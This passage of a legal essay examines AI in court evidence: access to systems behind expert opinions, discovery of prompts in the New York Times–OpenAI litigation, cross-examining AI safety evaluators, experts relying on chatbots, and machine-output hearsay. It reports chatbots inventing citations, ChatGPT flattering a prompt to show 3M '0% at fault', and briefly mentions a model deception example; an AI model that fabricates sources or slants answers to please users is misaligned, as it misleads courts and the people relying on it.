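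The families could use OpenAI's own safety publications against it, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's statements when its opponent offers them. But if OpenAI offered the same publications to prove that its model had passed a safety test, they would be hearsay, and the company would need a witness.

### Access to the system

Questioning the witness may not be enough if only one side can examine the system behind the opinion. A New Jersey appeals court, the Superior Court's Appellate Division, dealt with this problem in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, police officers saw two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the path Corey Pickett had taken as he fled. The DNA on the revolver did not meet the standard for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent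 the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source.

Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, testified for two days at a hearing on whether the method was generally accepted. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code and records of its development. Perlin said that the program had about 170,000 lines, and that reading them at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

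Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code while supervised and filmed. The expert could take only handwritten notes, would have to hand them over afterwards, and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept most of the other terms. Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields about it. Pickett's lawyers proposed a protective order, a judge's order that limits who may see sensitive material and how they may use it. Under the proposed order, Adams would have worked on a stand-alone computer and copied relevant lines into his report. The parties would have filed everything under seal, and anyone who leaked the code would have faced civil and criminal penalties.

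The trial judge refused to order disclosure, and the appeals court reversed him. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code and to records of testing, bugs and changes, under a suitable protective order. Under the ruling, judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else relevant to the case.

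The prosecution countered with validation studies and with rulings from other courts that had admitted TrueAllele without a code review, and the Third Circuit later found the program reliable in Anderson. But Upturn, a group that studies the use of technology, told the New Jersey court that the version in Pickett's case was newer than every study. An independent review had also found serious errors in FST, a similar program developed by New York City's medical examiner. The court also relied on errors in the rival program STRmix, although STRmix (2021) replied that some of the outside groups' briefs had described its software incorrectly.

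The point about versions also applies to AI models, but reading a language model's code would reveal little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on its billions of weights. Opponents of an AI evaluation would usually gain more from running the same version with the same settings. Under the revised notes to proposed Rule 707, which Furman published, judges would ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, what records it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

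Courts have already made OpenAI hand over sensitive records on a large scale. In their copyright litigation, The New York Times and other news organisations first wanted 120 million ChatGPT conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their work, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

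In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein ordered the company to produce the whole sample. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected them sufficiently. The other conversations mattered because they could show whether ChatGPT competed with the plaintiffs' work. A safety case would also need conversations in which the model didn't fail, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

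### The prompts behind Exhibit J

OpenAI has demanded similar access to the Times's own tests. Exhibit J of the newspaper's complaint shows ChatGPT producing text that copies Times articles. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and to let the company question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

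It makes sense for the other side to request the tester's prompts and the number of attempts. A hundred copied passages are strong evidence if the tester got them in a hundred attempts with ordinary questions. They are much weaker evidence if the tester needed 10,000 attempts or pasted half of each article into the prompt first.

However, the law protects the work that lawyers and their consultants do to prepare a case. The opponent normally cannot question a consultant who will not testify. In 2024 OpenAI sought material from tests the New York Times had run before the lawsuit, citing another court's order. The Times pointed out that a judge had since overruled that order, according to Law360's *New York Times Says Judge Nixed Ruling OpenAI Cites* (2024). OpenAI and Microsoft later asked for everything that staff had typed into ChatExplorer, the newspaper's in-house AI tool, and Wang (2025)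 denied the request.

Courts also disagree about whether litigants' conversations with chatbots are protected from disclosure. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform were not protected. A magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a civil litigant who had no lawyer, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts grapple with privilege implications of AI*.

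No ruling on the March request has been publicly reported. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the judge could resolve the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If there is a trial and the consultant testifies as an expert, Rule 26 should require disclosure of the prompts, including the unsuccessful ones. If the consultant does not testify, the Times will need someone else to explain how the exhibit was produced.

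Both sides are inconsistent. OpenAI wanted to select which conversations to produce but now asks for all of the Times's prompts, while the Times wanted every conversation in the sample but has resisted handing over its own tests. The fairest rule would require anyone who shows a court the results of a test to disclose every attempt, while keeping the lawyers' notes about strategy private.

### Trade secrecy and the right to test

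Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed software like TrueAllele, and an AI developer could lose far more if a competitor obtained its model. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test prompts secret. Developers could train models to pass published tests, and some prompts about weapons would be dangerous to publish.

These are good reasons for a protective order, but not for keeping evidence from the opponent. Baker and Hobart's proposed rule for AI output, that a party who won't disclose cannot use the evidence, should also apply to safety evaluations. Contracts between evaluators and developers should not change this, because a promise of confidentiality does not normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena. If Transluce had agreed not to publish an example of deception, a judge could still order it to show the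 example to the other side's lawyers.

Access is harder to decide when a family needs the developer's model to prove its claim. A civil plaintiff cannot rely on a criminal defendant's constitutional rights, and judges must weigh the value of the material against the burden of producing it. The approach in Pickett still works reasonably well. A demand for all of OpenAI's research would fail because it is too broad, but a request to run the version the teenager used, with the company's instructions and filters in place, is specific and far less intrusive.

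Choosing an expert could cause more trouble. Both draft agreements in Pickett barred experts with commercial ties to competing products, and the same restriction would exclude many people who know enough to examine a frontier model. A judge could instead bar the expert from competing work for a year after the case.

### Cross-examining an evaluator

OpenAI's lawyer now questions the families' evaluator, who has testified that the model gave dangerous replies in 120 of 2,000 simulated conversations, or 6 per cent. Another AI model scored the conversations.

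| Question | Record that would answer it | If nobody kept the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version of the model did you test, and when? | A dated log with the exact version | She may be unable to show that she tested the product the teenager used, and the judge may exclude her opinion |
| 2. Did you test it with OpenAI's instructions and safety filters? | The settings for every run | She may have to limit her opinion to the model without them |
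| 3. Who wrote the prompts, and what did you ask them to do? | The prompts and the writers' instructions | Jurors may suspect that the writers were trying to provoke failures |
| 4. How many conversations did you run in total? | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Nobody can verify the 6 per cent, and the judge may exclude it |
| 5. When did you decide what counted as dangerous? | Dated scoring rules and any changes | She cannot disprove the suggestion that she changed the rules after seeing the results |
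| 6. How often is the scoring wrong? | Scores from people who checked a sample | She has no error rate to give the judge |
| 7. Where are the replies themselves? | Complete transcripts | Nobody can check her conclusions, and the judge will probably exclude them |
| 8. Have you ever criticised a test like this one? | Her publications and past testimony | The lawyer may find the criticism anyway, and she will seem to have hidden it |
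| 9. Who paid you, and who asked for changes to your findings? | Contracts, invoices and requests for redactions | Jurors may doubt her fairness, even if nobody influenced her |
| 10. What result would have changed your mind? | A plan that she wrote before testing | Jurors have only her word that any result could have |

The answers to the fourth and sixth questions could change her headline figure. If she had run 8,000 other conversations and found nothing dangerous, the rate would fall from 6 to 1.2 per cent. Even if the log is complete, scoring errors could have inflated the rate. Suppose the AI scorer caught every dangerous conversation but also flagged 4 per cent of the harmless ones. It would have wrongly flagged about 78 of the 1,958 harmless conversations, so only about 42 of the 120 it flagged would be dangerous. The true rate would then be about 2 per cent, which might still be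 alarming.

The second question could backfire if OpenAI had refused to give her the settings, because she could say so and jurors might blame the company for the gap.

The seventh matters more for AI than for most evidence because a chatbot's replies vary, so she could not recover deleted transcripts by repeating the test.

The consequences of a missing record also depend on why it is missing. An evaluator who deleted transcripts to save space, before anyone expected a lawsuit, probably did nothing wrong, but her opinion may still lack sufficient data under Rule 702. Once a party expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records. If it fails to do so and loses electronic records that cannot be replaced, the judge may act to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side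 of them.

A developer may struggle with these questions too. In January 2026 an OpenAI employee, Vinnie Monaco, testified on the company's behalf in the copyright litigation. Wang (2026) noted the plaintiffs' complaint that he could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on one of its filters, or say whether the filter covered their articles. She found him insufficiently prepared and gave the plaintiffs at least three and a half more hours to question him, according to MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026). She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

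In July the news organisations asked for penalties again. They accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, a claim the company called "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). The penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In a safety case, a similar penalty might hurt a developer more than a fine, because its experts would need that kind of data to show how rarely a model fails.

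## Experts who use AI to form their opinions

Cross-examiners now often ask for an expert's conversations with chatbots. Experts use AI to find documents, check sums, correct grammar and sometimes write whole reports. None of this is improper in itself, since experts have always relied on assistants and software. But courts hear experts for their judgment, and an expert can rely on AI so heavily that their opinion reflects little of that judgment.

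One way to tell help from delegation is to imagine striking out everything the tool produced. If the expert could still reach the opinion and explain each step, the tool only helped. Otherwise, the expert has delegated at least part of the opinion. Delegation can be acceptable if studies show how often the tool is wrong, as they do for STRmix. Without such evidence, the expert needs their own reasons for the opinion.

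An expert can consult AI without delegating his judgment to it, as happened in a New York lawsuit over an axe. The plaintiff's expert thought the maker should have pinned the head to the handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head, and the reply matched his opinion. The judge saw "little risk" that this had impaired his judgment, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. The matching reply added little support for his opinion, but his opinion did not depend on it.

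### Invented citations

In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert in LeDoux v. Outliers whose report cited academic articles that did not exist. In July the court had sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations across at least five filings. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* reports that the lawyer eventually admitted a role in preparing the expert reports. She said that two AI tools, which she did not understand how to use, had generated the citations. The experts apparently never checked them.

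The court held that the false citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702. Without his testimony, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence to proceed, so the court dismissed her claims permanently. The expert may never have used an AI tool. He signed a report that a lawyer had helped to prepare by relying on software, and doing so is arguably worse than using a chatbot carelessly. An English judge would say that the evidence was not the expert's own work.

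The earlier case Kohls v. Ellison (2025) concerned Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. The state's expert had used GPT-4o to draft a sworn declaration that cited two nonexistent articles and named the wrong authors for another. The state asked to file a corrected version. The judge credited the state's effort to correct the errors but refused the request and excluded the expert's testimony entirely, according to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*.

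Other judges have been more lenient. Anthropic's expert in a copyright case formatted her citations with the company's model, Claude, which produced one false citation. Because the citation linked to a real article, the judge struck only the paragraph that contained it, though she said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. In another group of federal cases, the court excluded none of the opinions of an expert named Sawyer, although he had failed to verify his sources. The ruling, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), relied on the "liberal thrust" of the evidence rules and left the matter to cross-examination. In Engilis, which binds the court in Tacoma, Christen rejected that phrase as a guide to Rule 702.

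Judges should ask how much of the opinion depended on the nonexistent sources. If one of ten cited studies does not exist, the other nine may still support the conclusion. But several nonexistent studies cast doubt on whether the expert read the rest, and that doubt justifies the result in Tacoma. The Minnesota ruling is harder to defend on grounds of reliability and makes more sense as a penalty for careless statements under oath.

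### Slanted prompts

In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding plant in Houston killed three people. Victims sued 3M, whose technicians had carried out safety checks on the alarm systems. A few weeks before the trial, 3M's lawyers hired an engineer named Autenrieth, who had never been an expert witness before, to testify about the standard of care those technicians had to meet.

Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an expert witness who asked ChatGPT for an expert report defending 3M's standard of care and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He also asked it what particular machines were and how to undermine a witness for the other side. The day before his deposition, the plaintiffs' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents, including a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed the sources for his draft and showed that he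 had used AI. During the deposition he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, although no judge had ordered him to.

Autenrieth first testified that AI had not written his report, then conceded that it had helped with "formatting and everything else", CBS News reported. 3M took him off its witness list, so the plaintiffs subpoenaed him and questioned him about the prompts in front of the jury. The plaintiffs said AI had written 90 per cent of the report. The jury returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to 3M, which says it will appeal. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers thinks calling Autenrieth affected the outcome, but nobody can check that.

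His defence was that he already had an opinion. His lawyer and 3M both said that he had reviewed the evidence himself before using ChatGPT to help draft the report. This is the axe expert's defence, and it would be a good one if the records supported it. ChatGPT histories are usually dated, so a lawyer could compare them with the expert's notes. An expert who had written down his conclusions and reasons before opening ChatGPT would be in a much stronger position than one who could offer only his word.

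The wording of the prompts matters whenever an expert relies on the answers. Autenrieth's prompts asked for the strongest argument for his client. If ChatGPT would write a persuasive zero-fault report whether 3M was blameless or entirely responsible, the report is not evidence of either. Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in law, told CBS News that these tools are sycophantic and give slanted answers. An expert who wants to use one as a check could ask the question neutrally, then ask for the best case on each side, including the one against their own view, and keep all the replies.

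### When AI writes the report

Cornwall Council asked the Family Court in England for care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote several expert reports. She did not disclose in her original report that she had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. She later said she had used it to organise information and draft, but not to analyse anything or form conclusions.

Two of the social worker's later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own wording, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. In the witness box, she said that Copilot had generated all of one report from her notes, but that the opinions were hers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) calls the judgment, *Cornwall Council v M and F*, apparently the first in England to consider an expert's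 use of AI in detail.

The judge, Flexman J, had no significant objection to transcription or to help with spelling and grammar. Generating a whole report was different, because Copilot had supplied the analysis, the subheadings and the order of the argument, and the result did not sound like the social worker who testified. The rules for family cases require experts to identify anyone who carried out a test or interview for the report, and the judge thought some uses of AI might be comparable to bringing in a third party. The court gave the social worker's evidence no significant weight, partly because she had used AI and partly because her evidence lacked rigour.

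The judge accepted that the line between presentation and authorship can be hard to draw. The social worker's position had some basis, since she had made the notes and Copilot only worked from them. But an opinion about whether children should stay with their parents depends on how the expert weighs many observations, and people often do that weighing as they write. Suppose the notes record a mother's missed appointments and her children's good progress at school. If Copilot presents the missed appointments as the main finding and the children's progress as a qualification, it has changed the balance, and a tired expert who checks only the facts will not notice.

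### Tools that nobody in court can explain

In *Abbott v Ministry of Defence*, former members of the British armed forces sued the Ministry over hearing loss. According to Mosby (2026), the judgment covers two test cases and several issues common to the other claims. Mr Justice Garnham gave no weight to expert evidence based on the output of one AI tool, because it was not possible to understand how the tool had reached its results or to question its workings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the judge did not analyse the point in detail.

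American judges have ruled in much the same way. In Jackson v. Nuvasive, a Delaware patent case, the judge excluded a damages expert's testimony, Dyer and colleagues report. The expert had used a tool called Derwent that gave each patent an impact score. He could not explain how it calculated the scores, and it had apparently listed the wrong owner for the patents in dispute. He did understand a second tool, IPLytics, but he gave its factors, including the number of inventors named on the patent, equal weight without explaining why.

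In Matter of Weber, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert used Copilot to cross-check his damages calculation but could not remember what he had typed. The court entered a single prompt several times and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general or for this task.

A court can reasonably expect a damages expert to know the formula behind a score. But nobody can fully trace why a large language model gave one answer and not another, so the reason given in Abbott, applied strictly, would bar every opinion that relied on such a model. Courts do not need to go that far, since a judge could accept a language model's output, as Sutton accepted STRmix's, if someone had thoroughly tested the model on the task in question. Weber's expert had no such tests, and nobody could run any on his prompt because he had lost it.

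### The dispute over Naomi Oreskes's prompts

An expert may also use AI to decide what to read. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell, alleging that it has not prepared a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for rising seas and stronger storms. The Foundation's expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and her assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to pick out useful documents from those Shell had handed over, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). Oreskes disclosed this in her May 2025 report and listed search terms. Shell also wanted the prompts and the outputs.

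On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts or formally state that none existed, with possible penalties if that statement proved untrue. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), he wrote that "[a]n expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing down the documents was part of the expert's methodology. The foundation had said that she used "search terms" and not "prompts", but Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration.

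The foundation objected, and on 3 June District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objection. The suspension was still in force on 2 December, Scarinci Hollenbeck reported. The foundation argues that Shell never served a formal request for the prompts. If Oliver agrees, he could cancel the order without deciding whether an expert must disclose prompts. The foundation also argues that Farrish should have applied a narrower rule for experts instead of a broad test of relevance, according to Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*. Shell answered that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*).

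Oreskes testified that the AI only sifted documents by keyword, that she read every document it selected, and that it generated nothing in her report. Her testimony is a good answer to the charge that AI wrote her opinions. But Minerva26 points out that GPT-4o does not search by keyword as an index does. It responds to the whole instruction, so the same search term in a different instruction could produce a different set of documents.

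Reading everything the filter picked out also can't show what it missed. Suppose Shell produced 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 mattered, and the filter picked out 1,500, including 1,200 that mattered. Oreskes would find most of the 1,500 useful and would not know about the 800 that the filter missed. She could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the 98,500 rejected documents. A sample of 500 would contain about four that mattered, which suggests that the filter missed between 200 and 2,000. A larger sample would narrow the range. Kaurov has said that he did not keep a complete log of prompts and outputs, so this check may be the best one left.

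The protection for lawyers' and consultants' preparation will probably not help Oreskes, because she is going to testify. It did help the writers who sued in Tremblay v. OpenAI and attached ChatGPT summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all of their prompts, including unsuccessful ones, but in 2024 a federal court in California protected the testing, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

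### Declaring the use of AI

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents shortly after the Cornwall judgment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the report recommends changing the Civil Procedure Rules to require experts to declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substantive content of their reports. Experts would not have to declare using AI to correct grammar. The rule would cover the use of Copilot in the Cornwall case, and probably a filter like Oreskes's too, because it influences which evidence the expert sees.

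The word "influences" makes the proposal useful but leaves a lot to the expert's own judgement. The Cornwall social worker at first described Copilot's role as organising and drafting, and might honestly have thought that nothing needed declaring. A simpler rule would require experts to declare every use except spelling, grammar and transcription, and to keep their prompts. In Florida, by contrast, anyone who signs a court filing has since June 2026 had to vouch that the legal authorities in it exist, but need not say whether they used AI, according to Minerva26.

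Courts will sometimes have to detect undeclared AI use. Apple argued that an expert's "increased use of the em dash" showed that she had used AI, and the court called this evidence "unimpressive". Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's text, may give better evidence. Google already marks text from Gemini, and Anthropic has said that future Claude models will do the same. But a watermark can only indicate that a model probably produced the words, not whether the expert had already formed the opinion.

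### A language model as judge of another model

In the case In re Mosaic LLM Litigation, authors are suing the AI company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML in San Francisco. MosaicML admits downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books. The authors' expert wants to testify that a model memorised their works and styles. He tested this using an "LLM as judge", meaning that one language model assessed another's output.

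In a lawsuit brought by authors, the defendants argue that the plaintiffs' witness prompted ChatGPT and parroted its outputs, which does not qualify him as an expert given the limitations of language models (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that he is an expert in training and using such models, that he easily passes a low bar for admissibility, and that relying on a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

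Judge Charles Breyer has not ruled on the dispute because he moved the hearing from 30 October 2026 to a video hearing on 18 December. There he will also consider both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) names Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley as the witnesses challenged in the motions to exclude testimony.

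Using software does not disqualify an expert, but the claim of a "low bar" is hard to reconcile with Engilis. The defendants' complaint about parroting has some force, because an expert who only passes on ChatGPT's verdicts is a conduit, as Russell would have been for other people's estimates. But the defendants confuse the witness's qualifications with his method. Someone may know a great deal about language models and still use one in a way that nobody has tested.

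Part of the opinion may not need an AI judge. An ordinary program can compare a model's output with a book and find the longest run of identical words. Paraphrase and style are harder because no simple program measures them. ChatGPT might also recognise a character from a famous novel in the output and conclude that the other model memorised the book, when that model could have learned the name from a review.

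The best check would be to compare the AI judge's scores with those of human readers. The expert would give a random sample of outputs to several people who did not know which side was paying, which model had written each passage, or what score the AI judge had given it. The sample should include passages from a model that never trained on the books, because any memorisation the AI judge reports there is an error.

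A high rate of agreement can mislead when memorisation is rare. Suppose the readers mark 100 of 1,000 passages as memorised, and the AI judge marks 150, including 80 of those 100. They agree on 910 passages, or 91 per cent. But a judge that always answered "no" would agree on 90 per cent, and 70 of the AI judge's 150 positive findings are wrong by the readers' standard. Statisticians use Cohen's kappa to correct for the agreement expected by chance. Here chance would produce 78 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The expert should report kappa along with both kinds of error, which here are 70 false positives and 20 missed passages.

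The expert should also run the AI judge several times on each passage, since the court in Weber got different answers from one prompt. If the judge marks a passage as memorised 30 per cent of the time, an expert who runs it five times and accepts any positive result has an 83 per cent chance of counting that passage as memorised. The expert should fix the number of runs and the rule for combining them in advance. Repeated runs measure only consistency, and a biased judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

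Disclosing the prompts would let the defendants check whether the wording biased the results. For example, "Does this passage copy the author?" may produce more positive findings than "How similar are these passages, if at all?", and the defendants could run both prompts to compare. They would also need the model's exact version and its full replies.

Careful testing may not be enough to support the opinion about style. If the human readers often disagree about whether a passage copies an author's style, the expert has no reliable standard for checking the AI judge. The expert would then do better to testify only about copying that the readers could agree on.

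## Animals, instruments and AI models: testimony about subjects that are not people

A sniffer dog, a blood-testing machine and an AI model that marks a passage as copied can all supply information that a court wants, but none of them can swear to tell the truth or explain an answer under questioning. Courts had this problem long before they had computers. A person has to speak for the animal or machine, and that person may unknowingly add something of their own.

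### Horses, dogs and elephants

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a psychologist, a zoo director and a circus owner found no trickery. The researcher Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, but less than a tenth of the time otherwise.

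Pfungst found the reason by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they straightened up almost invisibly, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing this, and Pfungst himself kept giving the cue even after he discovered it.

Cross-examination would probably not have exposed this, because von Osten sincerely believed in his horse. An experiment exposed it by using a questioner who did not know the answer, a precaution researchers call blinding. An expert who prompts a chatbot while knowing which reply would help the client needs the same precaution.

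Police dogs raise the same difficulty. In Florida v. Harris (2013), an officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. The officer found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect. At a later stop Aldo alerted to the same truck, and the officer found nothing of interest. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors relying on a dog must produce records that include the dog's mistakes in the field.

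The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that field records can mislead, since a dog that seems wrong may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. She thought controlled tests were a better guide, and that a dog's certification or recent training could be enough if the defendant did not undermine it. The defendant may cross-examine the officer, including about whether he cued the dog, "consciously or not". The case concerned only whether the police had probable cause for a search, which requires less than Rule 702 does for expert testimony.

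Kagan was right about lingering smells, but controlled tests can't show how often an alert on the road is correct. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cars contain drugs, and a dog alerts to 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It will alert to 19 cars with drugs and 49 without. So a dog with excellent test results would be wrong about most of the cars it picked out, and this would show up in field records.

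Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested the handler's influence on the dog in *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011). Eighteen teams, each with a handler and a dog that detected drugs or explosives, did eight short searches. The researchers hid no drugs or explosives, so every alert was a mistake. In half of the searches, they told the handler that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In half, they hid food or toys to distract the dog. Some searches had both and some had neither.

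The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. The average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but searches without a paper marker were more likely to end with no alert at all. When there was a marker, handlers reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere, and the paper affected where they reported alerts more than the food and toys did. Because the handlers reported the alerts, the study can't show whether they cued their dogs or announced alerts the dogs never gave. The difference hardly matters to a defendant, since the court hears from the handler either way. The error rate is less informative, because the researchers had led handlers to expect to find something.

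Some courts limit what such evidence can prove. In Winfrey v. State (2010), Texas's highest criminal court acquitted a man whose murder conviction rested mainly on bloodhounds that had matched his scent to the victim's clothes three years after the killing. The court held that a dog's identification in a scent line-up can support other evidence but is not enough to convict on its own.

An opinion about an animal's mind is harder to check, because no physical search can confirm it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked the New York courts to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, through habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful imprisonment. It filed affidavits from elephant researchers, including Joyce Poole and Cynthia Moss, about elephants' memory, planning, empathy and self-awareness. In some of the research, scientists put a visible mark on one side of Happy's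 head and an invisible one on the other. She looked in a mirror and repeatedly touched the visible mark, but two other elephants did not.

The zoo's staff answered that the group's experts had not examined Happy, and that moving her to a sanctuary could distress her. This would have been a serious objection in a dispute about her welfare, because someone who has studied hundreds of wild elephants may still be wrong about one that has lived in a zoo for over forty years.

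In June 2022 New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two, without having to choose between the experts. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and that an animal's mental abilities do not make it a legal person. The dissenting judges thought the affidavits mattered because they would have allowed the court to decide whether the confinement was unjust. On the majority's view of the law, the researchers' evidence did not help to decide the legal question, even if it was all correct. Testimony about AI catastrophe failed for much the same reason in Musk's case.

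### Why a machine's output is not hearsay

The federal hearsay rule covers statements by a "person". A dog's alert falls outside it, and so does a machine's reading.

In United States v. Washington (2007), prosecutors accused a man of driving under the influence of alcohol and the drug PCP. Technicians ran his blood through laboratory machines, but the prosecution called only the laboratory's director, who interpreted the data. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states held, by two votes to one, that the raw data came from the machines rather than the technicians, so it was not hearsay and the right to confront witnesses did not apply. The dissenting judge thought the majority gave too little weight to the technicians' role in the testing.

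In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An agent had recorded the location with a GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital pin at those coordinates. The Ninth Circuit said that a pin a person had placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay, but that this one was not, because the program had placed it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates.

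These courts read the rule correctly. The hearsay rule exists so that the opponent can test a speaker's honesty, memory and eyesight through questioning, and a machine has none of these to test. Both courts recognised that machines can malfunction, but said that the authentication rules deal with this. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. However, this test is much easier to meet than Rule 702, because the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept that the process is accurate. That may be enough for a pin on a map, but it is too little for a program that draws conclusions as an expert would.

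New York's highest court considered a program of the second kind in People v. Wakefield (2022), less than two months before it ruled on Happy. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, the DNA software in the Pickett and Anderson cases, to link John Wakefield to a strangling. His lawyers wanted the source code and argued that it was in effect a witness against him. The court held that scientists generally accepted the method, and that the source code was not the maker of a statement even if the program used some form of artificial intelligence. Mark Perlin, who developed the program, testified and answered questions about it.

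This makes sense for TrueAllele because Perlin and his colleagues chose its statistical assumptions and could defend them. But nobody chose the weights of a large language model, so no engineer could defend them in the same way.

### The English presumption that computers work

English law once required more proof for computer records than for records from other machines. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who offered a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical as computers became more complicated, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then returned to the older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

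The defendant therefore has to find evidence of a fault, usually in somebody else's records. The subpostmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over Horizon were in this position.

The presumption also treats a program's general reliability as if it settled whether the program was right in a particular case. Suppose accounting software wrongly shows a shortfall on one day in 1,000, while managers steal on one day in 10,000. The software is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but about ten of every eleven shortfalls it reports are false. A court that presumed the software was working would usually blame an innocent manager.

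Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is reasonable, because it would be impractical to call a software engineer at every trial that involves a text message. But it would be hard to apply to a phone that uses AI to sharpen photographs as they are taken.

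Parliament already treats the information people enter into a machine differently from the machine itself. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, the party offering the output as evidence must prove that the information was accurate. The Act does not change the presumption that the machine was properly set up.

### Proposed Rule 707

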